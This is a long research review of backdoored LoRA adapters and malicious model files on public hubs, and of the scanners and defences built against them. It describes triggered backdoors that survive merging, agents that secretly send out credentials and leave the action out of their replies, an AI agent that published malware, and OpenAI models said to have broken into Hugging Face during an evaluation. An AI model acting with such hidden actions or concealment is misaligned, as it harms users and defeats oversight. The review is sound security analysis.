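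Users also merge adapters, for instance one for an oil-painting style with one for a character, and upload the result. When Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned oil-painting adapter with a clean one at equal weight, prompts containing the trigger and both adapters' advertised words still produced the phishing address 97% of the time. When the clean adapter had 1.5 times the weight of the poisoned one, the rate fell to 72.8%. At that weighting, the address appeared in 29.4% of pictures when the prompt contained the trigger but neither advertised word, and in 75.2% when it contained the trigger and the poisoned adapter's advertised word. People who use the merged file for the poisoned adapter's style are therefore the most likely to see the address.

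They then merged in clean adapters one at a time to imitate a chain of users building on each other's work. The success rate was 100% at every step for both the logo and the address. The paper's abstract mentions more than five remixes, but the results stop at five. The list of adapters used has only five entries, one of which appears to be the poisoned adapter, so the last step may be the fourth merge.

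If each user had averaged two adapters, the poison would have been at half strength after the first merge and at a sixteenth after the fourth. In the strength tests, the address in the oil-painting adapter had a 0% success rate at a strength of 0.5. A constant 100% success rate is hard to reconcile with averaging, so the "equal" merges must have added each new adapter while leaving the poisoned one at or near full strength. Many users do combine adapters this way. But someone who averages them, or turns each one down to stop the styles from clashing, would probably weaken the lure a great deal, and a chain of such users would spread it poorly.

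### What people noticed

An attacker needs an adapter that people will want to use. In an online study that collected 1,200 answers, Chen and colleagues tested whether poisoning an adapter noticeably changes the style of its pictures. Participants saw a picture from a clean adapter beside one from its poisoned version and rated how similar their styles were from 0 to 10. Average ratings ranged from 7.2 to 9.3 across adapters and settings. Two pictures from the same clean adapter scored 8.13, so participants saw no consistent difference in style between clean and poisoned versions.

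The study does not show whether people would notice the backdoor. All the pictures came from trigger-free prompts about a man playing soccer. Participants were also told to judge the style and ignore the content, so they were supposed to disregard a stray logo on the player's shirt.

In a separate comparison, evaluators judged the poisoned adapter's picture the better-looking of a pair 40% to 60% of the time, and about half the time on average. The rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each is based on a small number of comparisons, but they are enough to rule out an obvious loss of quality.

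### What Civitai and Liblib checked

Both sites accepted the poisoned adapters without a warning, and their online generators ran them. According to Chen and colleagues, the sites use automatic scanners and human reviewers to moderate preview pictures, and they compare file hashes to catch people who repost somebody else's adapter. The hash comparison doesn't test what the weights do. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a review process that relies heavily on the publisher's own description, tags, trigger words and sample images, all of which a malicious publisher can make look harmless.

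The test of the sites was narrower than the abstract suggests. It covered only the logo and the phishing address, because uploading adapters for banned images would have broken the sites' rules. Chen and colleagues also kept the uploads private and deleted them straight after the experiments, so no other user could report them and a later scan had little time to find them. The researchers acknowledge this and make no claim about delayed scans or user reports. The test does show that the files passed the sites' checks at upload.

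There is even less evidence that a poisoned adapter would spread. In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues published harmless variants of popular adapters, which gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. They deleted these files too, to avoid drawing users away from the originals. The pilot makes it plausible that a free lookalike can find its first users quickly, but it does not show how many would have kept it, merged it or uploaded a new version. One day of downloads for a few files is also a poor basis for a forecast. The "virus-like" spread in the paper took place in a laboratory chain that the researchers built themselves. They report no case of an outsider publishing such an adapter or of a user being harmed by one.

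Chen and colleagues twice reported their findings, with examples, to the safety teams of both sites. They say both acknowledged the reports but mentioned no detailed plans to deal with the problem. The researchers are keeping the attack code out of public repositories and offer it on request to verified researchers and the sites' security teams.

### Why a second trigger word is easy to hide

The clean oil-painting adapter responds to an advertised trigger word, "bichu". A poisoned version also responds to a second word, which the publisher does not list on the model's page.

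The weights do not record which of the two words the publisher declared. Liu and Zhang give a rough derivation of how a trigger leaves its mark on them, and the same reasoning covers an honest trigger word. Suppose a word occurs in n training captions. The vector that represents it varies a little with the rest of the caption but keeps a common part, h̄. For each caption, training shifts the layer's weights by an amount proportional to the word's vector and to an error signal δ, which indicates how the layer's output should change. If the variations between captions are small, the shifts add up to roughly

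BA ≈ −η (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) h̄ᵀ

where η is the learning rate. When a user later types a word with the vector h, the adapter changes the layer's output by

BA h ≈ −η (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) (h̄ · h)

The last factor, h̄ · h, measures how well the two vectors line up. It is large for the word that the captions repeated and small for an unrelated one. The adapter therefore reacts most strongly to the words it met most often in training, and the formula has no term for whether the publisher mentioned them on the page. (Real training adjusts B and A separately, so the sum is only an approximation, and PoisonLoRA's secret phrase gets into the weights by direct editing. The result is again a strong reaction to a particular phrase.)

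One version of Liu and Zhang's detection method checks a single prompt and flags it if any word causes an unusually strong reaction. It caught 69% and 75.6% of the triggered prompts for two variants of MasqLoRA, another attack that hides in image adapters, but at least 94% in each of the other 13 settings. They attribute the two lower rates to legitimate activation words in the harmless prompts, which also caused strong reactions and made the hidden trigger stand out less.

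Detection is still possible despite this likeness. The same method caught every triggered prompt for PoisonLoRA, even though its harmless prompts also contained legitimate activation words. When Liu and Zhang scanned whole adapters without knowing the trigger, they flagged 95.83% of the rebuilt hijacking adapters and all of those with a secret phrase. They also flagged 10.95% of 840 popular public adapters that they assumed were clean.

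False alarms were a bigger problem for PEFTGuard, an existing detector that Chen and colleagues tried. In all but one configuration, it caught every poisoned adapter but also flagged between 32% and 76% of the clean ones.

Searching for the trigger by generating pictures is slow. Chen and colleagues let a program evolve prompts for more than 24 hours on one graphics processor, looking for words that made a poisoned adapter behave differently from the base model. It found neither of the two triggers they tested. For the phishing adapter, it found three unrelated words that produced fragments of text resembling the hidden address, which would make a reviewer suspicious. For the logo adapter, it produced only images of people in casual clothes, which would not raise suspicion.

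Qiu and colleagues work on a related problem, an adapter whose page conceals its main purpose, such as imitating a real person. Their method uses the adapter's weights, not the publisher's description, to find a prompt that brings out the main thing the adapter learned. For a poisoned watercolour adapter, that prompt would probably produce watercolours, because the method looks for the dominant concept and sets incidental ones aside. A site could use it to catch pages that misrepresent an adapter's purpose, but it would be less help when a page describes the purpose accurately and omits a backdoor.

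### Logos that need no trigger

PoisonLoRA requires a publisher who knows the adapter is poisoned. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, CVPR 2025) describes an attack in which the publisher may be as unsuspecting as the users. The attacker blends a logo into an attractive set of pictures, leaves the captions unchanged and shares the set. Someone else then trains an adapter on the pictures and publishes it in good faith.

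The attack uses training images that repeat an object their captions never mention. When a caption names an object, training can link the object to that word. Without a word to link it to, the model learns to draw the repeated object whatever the prompt. Jang and colleagues first showed this by training Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of a toy in many places, with captions that did not describe the toy. When they asked for "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in every picture.

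This attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the strict sense, and an error trigger rate doesn't apply because the attacker wants the logo everywhere. Jang and colleagues instead measured how often the logo appeared in 100 pictures generated from varied prompts, averaged over eight invented logos. They trained adapters for Stable Diffusion XL on two collections, one of general pictures and one of tarot cards. With a quarter of the training pictures poisoned, the logo appeared in 10.5% of new pictures for the general collection and 14.25% for the tarot collection. With all of them poisoned, the rates were 45% and 39.68%.

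These rates are much lower than PoisonLoRA's, and reaching them takes far more poisoned pictures. Much of the difference comes from the lack of a trigger. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on backpacks, so that the word "backpack" served as a trigger, poisoning 5% of the general collection put the logo in 48.5% of the generated pictures. Without a trigger, even a fully poisoned collection did not reach that figure. Needing so many poisoned pictures would stop an attacker who can slip only a few into somebody else's collection, but it matters less to one who publishes the whole collection.

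An honest publisher is more likely to see this logo than to stumble on a secret phrase. Even at the lowest rate, 10.5%, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of twenty ordinary test pictures would show it. Recognising it as a problem is harder, because an unfamiliar emblem on a backpack looks like decoration. If the publisher misses it, the logo can spread to other models trained on the first model's pictures. When Jang and colleagues trained second models this way, the logo still appeared in all four trials, though less often. Its rate fell from 51% to 43% in the trial where it persisted best, and from 18% to 7% where it persisted worst.

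The best place to catch the poisoning is in the training pictures. People and GPT-4o seldom flagged the poisoned pictures when they inspected them one at a time. But when Jang and colleagues showed GPT-4o several pictures together and asked about the whole set, it could pick out the repeated logo, and it then found the logo consistently in further pictures. They report this from examples and did not measure how often it works. A publisher can do something similar by viewing a few dozen training pictures side by side and looking for anything that keeps appearing although no caption mentions it.

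## Language-model adapters that carry a backdoor through merging

The chain of remixes that Chen and colleagues built relied on other users to merge a poisoned image adapter into their own work. An attacker can also merge the adapters himself before publishing. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this with language models. They trained an adapter that held only a backdoor, merged it with adapters for tasks such as coding or answering medical questions, and checked whether the result could still perform the task and whether the backdoor still worked.

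Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors directly into a coding adapter and a maths adapter for Meta's language model Llama-2-7B in the first version of the work, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*. One backdoor made the model hostile to Joe Biden. With the coding adapter, the score for its answers about him fell from 73 to 30 on a scale where 100 is most positive. Another backdoor made the model mention Amazon in 85% of its answers about OpenAI, which it never did with the clean adapter. The coding and maths scores changed little. But each poisoned adapter needed its own training, which the merging attack avoids.

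### One backdoor, many useful adapters

In May 2025, Hugging Face listed 796 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later model in the same family. With merging, an attacker who wants poisoned copies of a hundred of them can train the backdoor once and add it to each adapter by simple arithmetic. Mixing poisoned examples into the training data for each task would take a hundred datasets and a hundred training runs. Training each finished adapter further on the backdoor alone would also take a hundred runs, and on Llama this usually wrecked the adapter, cutting the average score on commonsense questions from 87.5 to 41.3. The backdoor only fits adapters for the same backbone, so a popular backbone is the best target.

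Liu and colleagues argue that merging also solves the attacker's problem of finding users. Few people would download a stranger's copy of a whole language model when the developers offer the original, but they might try a stranger's adapter if it makes the model better at medicine.

That argument compares the poisoned adapter with having no adapter, but users can also download the clean adapter the attacker copied, which is free on the same hub and usually works slightly better. The attacker has to get users to find his copy first or believe it is an improvement. The lookalikes that Chen and colleagues published suggest this is possible, but the LoRATK experiments did not test whether anyone would choose the poisoned files.

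### How a sum hides its parts

Suppose the task adapter changes a weight matrix W by B₁A₁ and the backdoor adapter changes it by B₂A₂. If the attacker gives them the weights w₁ and w₂, a layer with the merged adapter computes with

W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂

He can store the two updates as one ordinary adapter by placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices:

B = [ w₁B₁ | w₂B₂ ],  A = [ A₁ ; A₂ ]

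Multiplying B by A gives exactly the sum above. B has r₁ + r₂ columns, so the merged update has a rank of at most r₁ + r₂. Two adapters of rank 16 therefore become one of rank 32 or less. That rank doesn't reveal the merge, because an honest author might also have chosen rank 32, and the format doesn't require the publisher to say what went into the file.

(Some tools add the thin matrices before multiplying them. The product (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) then contains two extra terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which nobody trained and which can disturb both functions.)

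Someone who has the original task adapter can undo the merge by subtracting w₁B₁A₁ from the product BA, which leaves w₂B₂A₂, the backdoor adapter's whole contribution. The comparison should use the products because many pairs of thin matrices have the same product, and a merging tool may store a different pair from the one it received. Unless the publisher claims to have improved a named adapter, it is hard to know which one to subtract, and a hub would have to try many candidates. Even with the right adapter subtracted, the remainder shows only that the publisher added something, which could be a harmless second adapter.

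The same subtraction works when someone has merged an adapter into the base model and published the whole model. Apart from rounding, the difference between the published matrix and the official one has the adapter's low rank. Subtraction recovers the change to the weights, but it doesn't show what the change was meant to do.

### What survived the merge

The current version of LoRATK uses three kinds of backdoor: when triggered, one makes the model comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), one makes it insult the user, and one makes it refuse to help. The triggers are three artificial words or phrases from a public benchmark, and few users would type most of them by chance.

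Liu and colleagues tested these on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The tasks were answering commonsense questions (eight sets) and medical exam questions, solving short programming problems and, on Llama only, imitating a television character. Before merging, the backdoor adapters worked almost every time. The table gives the results after a simple merge, in which both adapters change the same kinds of layer, and after the merge that the paper recommends.

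| Backbone and task | Clean adapter's task score | Simple merge: task score | Simple merge: attack success | Recommended merge: task score | Recommended merge: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, commonsense | 87.5 | 85.9 | 55.3% | 84.7 | 95.8% |
| Llama, medicine | 65.0 | 60.2 | 84.8% | 62.5 | 98.1% |
| Llama, coding | 43.7 | 18.6 | 96.4% | 34.0 | 99.6% |
| Llama, role-play | 26.8 | 24.1 | 80.8% | 26.2 | 96.4% |
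| Mistral, commonsense | 86.2 | 75.2 | 68.7% | 85.7 | 72.6% |
| Mistral, medicine | 60.0 | 21.6 | 98.7% | 57.5 | 99.4% |
| Mistral, coding | 34.3 | 3.0 | 96.3% | 26.3 | 99.4% |

Prompts in the first three rows contained one trigger each and those in the other four contained all three, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, although most figures average over several backdoors and adapter layouts.

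The recommended merge barely lowers scores in commonsense, medicine or role-play, but it lowers coding scores by more than a fifth on both backbones. A programmer who compared the poisoned adapter with the original might well notice the drop, and the paper's claim that a merged adapter keeps both abilities is too broad for coding. *JailbreakLoRA* (2026) describes the same general difficulty, that the attack and the useful tasks are largely unrelated aims and tend to interfere with each other during training. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the recommended merge still had a success rate of about 97% for both coding and medicine.

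The attack success rates also need some caution because each average includes jailbreaks, which the test counts as successful if the model does not refuse a harmful request. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed experimentally that training on a harmless task can itself make a model refuse less often. The LoRATK results don't include attack success rates for the clean adapters, so it isn't clear how many of the jailbreaks would have succeeded without the backdoor.

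This matters most for the simple merge, where jailbreaks on Llama's commonsense adapters succeeded about 98% of the time, compared with roughly 28% for insults and 41% for refusals. The insult and refusal rates are better evidence about merging, because a normal model rarely insults its user or refuses a harmless question. By those rates, the simple merge weakened the backdoor much more than the 55% average suggests.

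### Why some merges weakened the backdoor

A language model of this kind alternates between attention layers, which let each word draw on the words before it, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's vector separately. Attention layers use four matrices, called query, key, value and output. An adapter can change any combination of these matrices, and many adapters on Hugging Face change only query and value.

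When Liu and colleagues merged such an adapter with a backdoor located in the same two matrices, the insults appeared for only 11% of triggered prompts and the refusals for 14.5%. When the backdoor was in the feed-forward layers instead, the rates were 93.5% and 96%.

They conclude that a backdoor mainly resides in the feed-forward layers. In one test, deleting the feed-forward part of a backdoor adapter that changed every type of layer reduced the success rate from 100% to zero. The first version reported a similar but weaker effect, with mentions of Amazon falling from 92.5% to 35% and no loss in the maths score.

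However, deleting the feed-forward part of every suspect adapter would not reliably remove backdoors. When Liu and colleagues trained the task and the backdoor together, adapters that changed only the query and value weights in the attention layers still reached a 100% success rate.

Overlap between the matrices that two adapters change can't fully explain why merging fails, even though each adapter was trained without the other's changes. When both adapters changed all four attention matrices, the overlap was complete, but the average success rate was still 96.5%. It dropped to 61.5% when both changed the feed-forward layers as well. The paper doesn't explain this pattern, and some of it may be chance because each setting was run only once.

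The merge weights also matter. In a separate set of runs on Llama, a backdoor in the feed-forward layers worked 91% of the time when both adapters had full weight and 67% when each had half. Halving both weights is equivalent to loading the full merged adapter at a strength of 0.5, so these figures also show how much a user would weaken the backdoor by lowering the strength. The task score rose slightly at half weight, from 84.9 to 86.7, but a backdoor that works two thirds of the time is still serious.

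A backdoor with one fixed reply was the least effective after merging. In the simple merge, the fixed insult appeared in fewer than 1% of triggered prompts. A researcher who tests merging as a defence against this kind of backdoor will therefore overestimate how well it works.

Some merges preserved the backdoor but made the adapter worse at its task. When the task adapter changed only the query and key weights, the recommended merge left the refusal backdoor working 95.5% of the time, but the commonsense score fell to 55.8, below the 70.4 that Llama scores with no adapter. Most likely the model had begun to refuse ordinary questions, though the scores alone don't prove it. Users would soon discard such an adapter, but this layout is uncommon on Hugging Face, so the attacker loses little.

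### Defences that Liu and colleagues tried

Defenders can also use merging, though it did little against backdoors in these tests. An existing method trains a "safety adapter" on examples of good behaviour and merges it into a suspect adapter to make the model less harmful. This lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 90.6% on poisoned medical adapters, and from 99.6% to 98.5% on coding adapters. The merge also reduced the suspect adapter to 60% of its weight, so the safety training may not have caused even this small improvement. Liu and colleagues point out that the method's inventors never proposed it as a defence against backdoors.

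Looking for odd output does not help much either. Average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, rose only from 7.88 with clean adapters to 8.16 with poisoned ones. A filter that judges one answer at a time cannot use such a small difference without rejecting many normal answers.

Users are also unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident. When the prompt contained only part of a trigger, the insults appeared 4.2% of the time and the refusals 3.6%. These figures don't measure how often ordinary prompts activate it.

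A hub could reject adapters that change a combination of layers few honest authors use. Liu and colleagues suggest this check, which would catch the crudest merges, but they also show that an attacker can get around it.

They also say that nobody can inspect LoRA weights directly for a backdoor. This claim is too strong if it covers automatic scanners, since Liu and Zhang's method flagged nearly all the poisoned image adapters in their tests.

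A May 2026 survey by Li and colleagues treats the release of a poisoned adapter as one of four main ways to attack a fine-tuned language model, and survival through merging as one of the attacker's aims. The survey divides defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues tested representative defences against attacks from other phases, the defences seldom worked. This is a problem for anyone who downloads a finished adapter, because they can only use defences that act after fine-tuning.

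The survey does not justify general alarm either. Attack success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. One attack that earlier work had reported as near-perfect on larger models failed completely on models with one to four billion parameters. The gap between Llama and Mistral in the LoRATK results is consistent with this. An attack's success rate on one base model is therefore a poor predictor of its success rate on another.

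### When the model can act

A poisoned language-model adapter can do harm without anyone reading its output, whereas a poisoned image adapter produces a picture that someone has to look at and be misled or offended by. In an *agent*, a program gives the model a list of tools, such as running a command or sending an email. The model answers with the name of a tool and the text to pass to it, and the program carries out the request and returns the result to the model for the next step. An attacker who controls the model's answer at one of these steps can therefore control a command on the user's machine.

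ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026) demonstrated a backdoor that survived merging. (An "abliterated" model is one edited so that it no longer refuses requests.) The security company trained the backdoor as a LoRA adapter, merged it into a seven-billion-parameter model and ran the result in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model made a hidden tool call in all 50 tests with the trigger and chose the correct tool in all 50 tests without it. In the full demonstration, the hidden call sent the project's stored credentials to an outside server. The experiment cost less than $50.

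Fifty tests of each kind are a small sample, and the company sells security products, but the result is hard to dismiss because a success rate well below 100% would still be enough to cause harm. The model also fetched its instructions from an internet address, so whoever controls that address can change what the backdoor does months after the model's release.

A backdoor weakened by merging can still be useful for stealing passwords, because an attacker may need only one success and keeps the password afterwards. A Nike logo in 11% of pictures would be a poor advertisement, but a backdoor that steals credentials in 11% of triggered requests would probably do so at least once in twenty such requests.

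The trigger can also come from the files, web pages and error messages that an agent reads. Microsoft researchers showed this with an attack called Lazarus, which edits a handful of neurons in the backbone instead of adding an adapter. In a test described in TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, an agent worked normally on a server for three turns, then encountered a common connection error and issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. Li and colleagues had found that older weight-editing attacks lose their effect on modern open models, but Lazarus is a reason not to rely on that finding. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

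A backdoored agent can also take a harmful action and leave it out of an otherwise good answer. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small adapter for an assistant at a fictional drug company. When a researcher asked for help with a confidential document, the model called the email tool to send the data to a stranger, then wrote a helpful reply that did not mention the email. The tool was a dummy, and Kaplan gives no success rate. He works for a company that sells software that monitors agents, so his conclusion that only such monitoring can catch a backdoor deserves some scepticism. But he is right that running the model on one's own computers does not prevent this attack. Doing so keeps prompts away from an outside provider, but the backdoor uses the access that the owner has given the agent.

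Even a model without tools can cause this kind of damage if people run the code it writes. Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep fine-tuned an open model to produce code that lets an attacker take over the machine running it. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, this took about an hour and cost less than $100. A programmer who reads the code before using it may spot the flaw, but no one has that chance when an agent runs its own commands.

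The LoRATK backdoors only produce text, and the demonstrations by ProjectDiscovery and Kaplan did not combine the backdoor with someone else's task adapter. TrojanPlugin, an earlier attack by Dong and colleagues, did merge a backdoor adapter with a general instruction-following one, and it makes the model insert malicious commands or write phishing emails. Kaplan reports that its triggers worked nearly every time.

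Liu and colleagues object that TrojanPlugin degrades more specialised adapters. In their role-play test, it reduced the task score from 26.8 to 6.1, while their own merging method kept it at 26.2. On Mistral, however, TrojanPlugin preserved coding ability better, scoring 30.1 against 26.3 for their method. An attacker who wanted a poisoned coding adapter could try both methods and publish whichever worked.

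## Malicious model files found on public hubs

The poisoned adapters described so far all came from researchers or security companies. Criminals have also put malicious files on public hubs, but in the known cases they used simpler methods: code that runs on the victim's computer, text that steers the model, or a counterfeit of a well-known release.

### Files that run code when someone loads them

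A pickle file can run arbitrary code as soon as a program loads it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) illustrates this with a model file that tries to delete everything on the machine.

Two studies from 2024 searched Hugging Face for malicious model files. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* found 14 models that execute a payload. *Models Are Codes* describes a detector that ran for three months on a copy of the hub kept by the Chinese company Ant Group and found 91 malicious models, published between March 2022 and June 2024, and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Seventy-six of the models used pickle or a variant of it. The other 15 used a feature of the Keras library that stores a custom function inside a model.

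Some of these files may not be the work of criminals. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article about similar finds, notes that many flagged models apparently came from a South Korean research network and may have been security experiments. Two models that the security company ReversingLabs found in February 2025 opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine, but ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a proof of concept. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours, and the developers of a pickle scanner improved it to catch files of this kind. The files in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* were more clearly the work of criminals. When someone loaded them, they immediately downloaded remote access trojans, programs that let an attacker control a computer remotely.

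One case from May 2026 involved files that resembled add-on modules. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository called "test-lora-weights" containing two files named like ordinary LoRA adapters. When Ali loaded them in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands, collected environment variables (where many people keep access keys) and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe but still let people download it.

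The repository's name suggests it was a test, and Ali's seems to be the only account of the attack. The same code could have run from a pickle file labelled as a ControlNet or a complete model, so the attack did not depend on how LoRA works.

### What safetensors prevents

The safetensors format has no place for such code. It can hold only weights and a single block of metadata, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A header lists the name, shape and position of each array.

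None of this shows what the weights do. Suppose a rank-16 adapter changes a matrix with 1,280 inputs. Its A matrix has 16 × 1,280 = 20,480 numbers, which take 40,960 bytes at two bytes each. The loader can check that the header reserves exactly this much space. But any 20,480 numbers form a valid matrix, including those that make a logo appear when the prompt contains "harbour". Converting a poisoned adapter from pickle to safetensors would strip any code but copy the numbers unchanged, so the backdoor would still work.

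PyTorch, the library behind most of these files, has also become safer. According to Unit 42, it now loads only weights by default, and it runs only functions from an approved list even when pickle loading is switched on. With default settings, a recent version should therefore have blocked the code in the files Ali found.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors is itself risky, because the converter has to load the pickle file first. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to impersonate the bot that converted files on Hugging Face. An attacker could then have proposed changes to other people's models in the bot's name, and even replaced the models, possibly with valid safetensors files containing altered weights.

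### A counterfeit OpenAI release

A safe file format doesn't protect a user who runs a script that comes with the model. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a counterfeit the company identified on 7 May. Its publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a start script.

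The script appeared to train a model while it downloaded a password stealer. On Windows, the stealer collected saved passwords, login cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed without showing an error. The stealer was hosted outside the repository, so the attacker could replace it at any time without changing a file that Hugging Face might scan again.

The counterfeit reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that a program could have generated. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims, though it may well have persuaded real people that the model was popular.

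HiddenLayer reported the counterfeit to Hugging Face, which removed it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script, all uploaded on 24 April, so the campaign had been running for about two weeks. The Hacker News (2026) connects the campaign to malware used by a Chinese group called Silver Fox because the two share internet infrastructure. HiddenLayer says only that the campaigns are "possibly linked".

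In November 2026, an AI agent published malicious models on Hugging Face. The security company JFrog discovered the case, which ThreatRoundup describes in *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A new account uploaded a supposedly improved version of Meta's Llama model that contained a password stealer and no weights. Fourteen seconds later, the stealer ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. The account returned within hours with another fake model, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

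Other criminals exploit only the hub's reputation. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, JFrog found 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face that led visitors to a password stealer on another site. The victims were looking for cheats for the game Roblox and never downloaded a model. Hugging Face disabled the pages.

### A gap in the safeguard of the diffusers library

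Some image models need custom code to run. Hugging Face's diffusers library, which many people use to run Stable Diffusion and attach add-on modules, is supposed to block such code unless the user allows it with the `trust_remote_code` setting. Zaban and Shani (2026), of the security company Zafran, showed in *FaceHugger* that a malicious repository could run code without this permission.

The library loaded a model in two stages. It first downloaded the files and checked whether the repository required custom code. It then read the downloaded files again and loaded any code it found. Because it checked only in the first stage, an attacker could bypass the check with code that stage missed. One flaw required the attacker to change the repository between two download requests about 0.3 seconds apart, so it would have affected only an occasional user of a popular model. Others could be exploited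 more reliably. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives the same root cause for three variants that another researcher had reported.

Zaban and Shani reported the two flaws on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face fixed all the variants in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to where the library loads the code. The fix came out on 30 April according to Zafran's timeline, or 1 May according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Zafran waited until 27 July to publish its research, which gave users almost three months to update.

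The library has about seven million downloads a month, so the flaws were serious, but Zaban and Shani do not report any attacks that used them. The flaws affect the function that loads a complete image-generation pipeline, and *FaceHugger* does not describe an attack through a single LoRA file. Users with older versions were at risk from the repository they loaded as the backbone and, in two variants, from a separate repository that supplied custom code.

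Zaban and Shani draw a comparison with a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face itself. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the intruder then collected credentials and reached several internal systems. OpenAI later said that its own models had carried out the break-in during an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that public models had changed. If the intruder had altered them, users could have received poisoned weights from a publisher who had done nothing wrong.

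### Malicious extensions for ComfyUI

Many people who use LoRA adapters and ControlNets work in ComfyUI, a free interface for Stable Diffusion. They build an image generator by connecting blocks called nodes, and they can install custom nodes written by other people. A custom node is ordinary program code that extends the interface without changing the backbone's behaviour. It is therefore not an add-on module in the sense used here, but it reaches the same users in much the same way.

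In June 2024, 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* reported on ComfyUI_LLMVISION, an extension that appeared to steal login credentials. A group named Nullbulge, which says it opposes AI-generated art, claimed responsibility on the extension's page and mocked the weak security of the account behind it. If the group had taken over an honest developer's account, checking the developer's reputation would not have protected users.

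ComfyUI (2025) responded with automatic scanning and stricter rules for its public node registry. It planned to phase out nodes that execute arbitrary text as code or install other software while they run. Developers of existing nodes had several months to comply, and one reader objected that this left risky nodes available in the meantime.

The scanning did catch a later attack, but only after people had installed the malware. According to ComfyUI's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem*, one account uploaded two malicious node packs between 17 and 19 October 2025, and the scanner flagged them on 21 October. A maintainer confirmed the malware that evening, and the registry banned both packs, which users had downloaded 790 times.

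Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes a campaign that searches for ComfyUI servers left open to the internet and installs malicious nodes on them, without having to persuade a user to install anything. Censys could see more than 1,000 exposed servers.

### Hidden text and programs in language-model files

People who run language models at home usually download them as GGUF files, which contain the weights, settings and chat template. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan, published by the security site Malspark on 27 November, of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, about one for every 650,000 repositories, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

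Three of the five came from an account called timdedid. When the user's message contained a certain common phrase, the chat template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with command-line access could carry out this instruction without the user seeing it. This worked much like a backdoor, with a trigger in the prompt and a hidden response, but both were readable text in the template, and the attacker did not have to alter the weights.

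The other two models came from an account called Mir2k, which had added a Windows remote access trojan to each file after the last array of weights. Programs that run GGUF files read only the parts listed in the header, so the models worked normally and no warning appeared. On 26 November, the publisher changed the templates so that every answer began with a command. Anyone who copied the command into the Windows command shell would have unpacked and started the trojan.

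Safetensors would have blocked the attached program, because its loader rejects files with leftover bytes, but not the templates, which safetensors models keep in a separate file. A repository for a language-model adapter can also include such a file, so anyone installing an adapter should check whether it includes a template.

The title's claim of more than 2,400 victims is too strong. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the text that would lead a user to start it. These two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and the count ended a day after the change, so most of their downloaders probably got a copy without that text. Users who got the later version still had to paste in the command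 to start the trojan.

黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November, when the download count was 2,807. The 379 downloads after Malspark's count are more worrying than the earlier ones because the harmful templates were already in place, though some of these downloads may have been by people investigating the attack.

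Hugging Face had known of the general method for more than a year. Pillar Security (2025) showed that instructions could be hidden in GGUF templates and reported this to Hugging Face in June 2025. According to Pillar, the platforms it contacted did not consider this a vulnerability of their own and left users to vet the models. Pillar also found that the template shown on a hub's page may differ from the one in the download, so a careful user should inspect the downloaded file.

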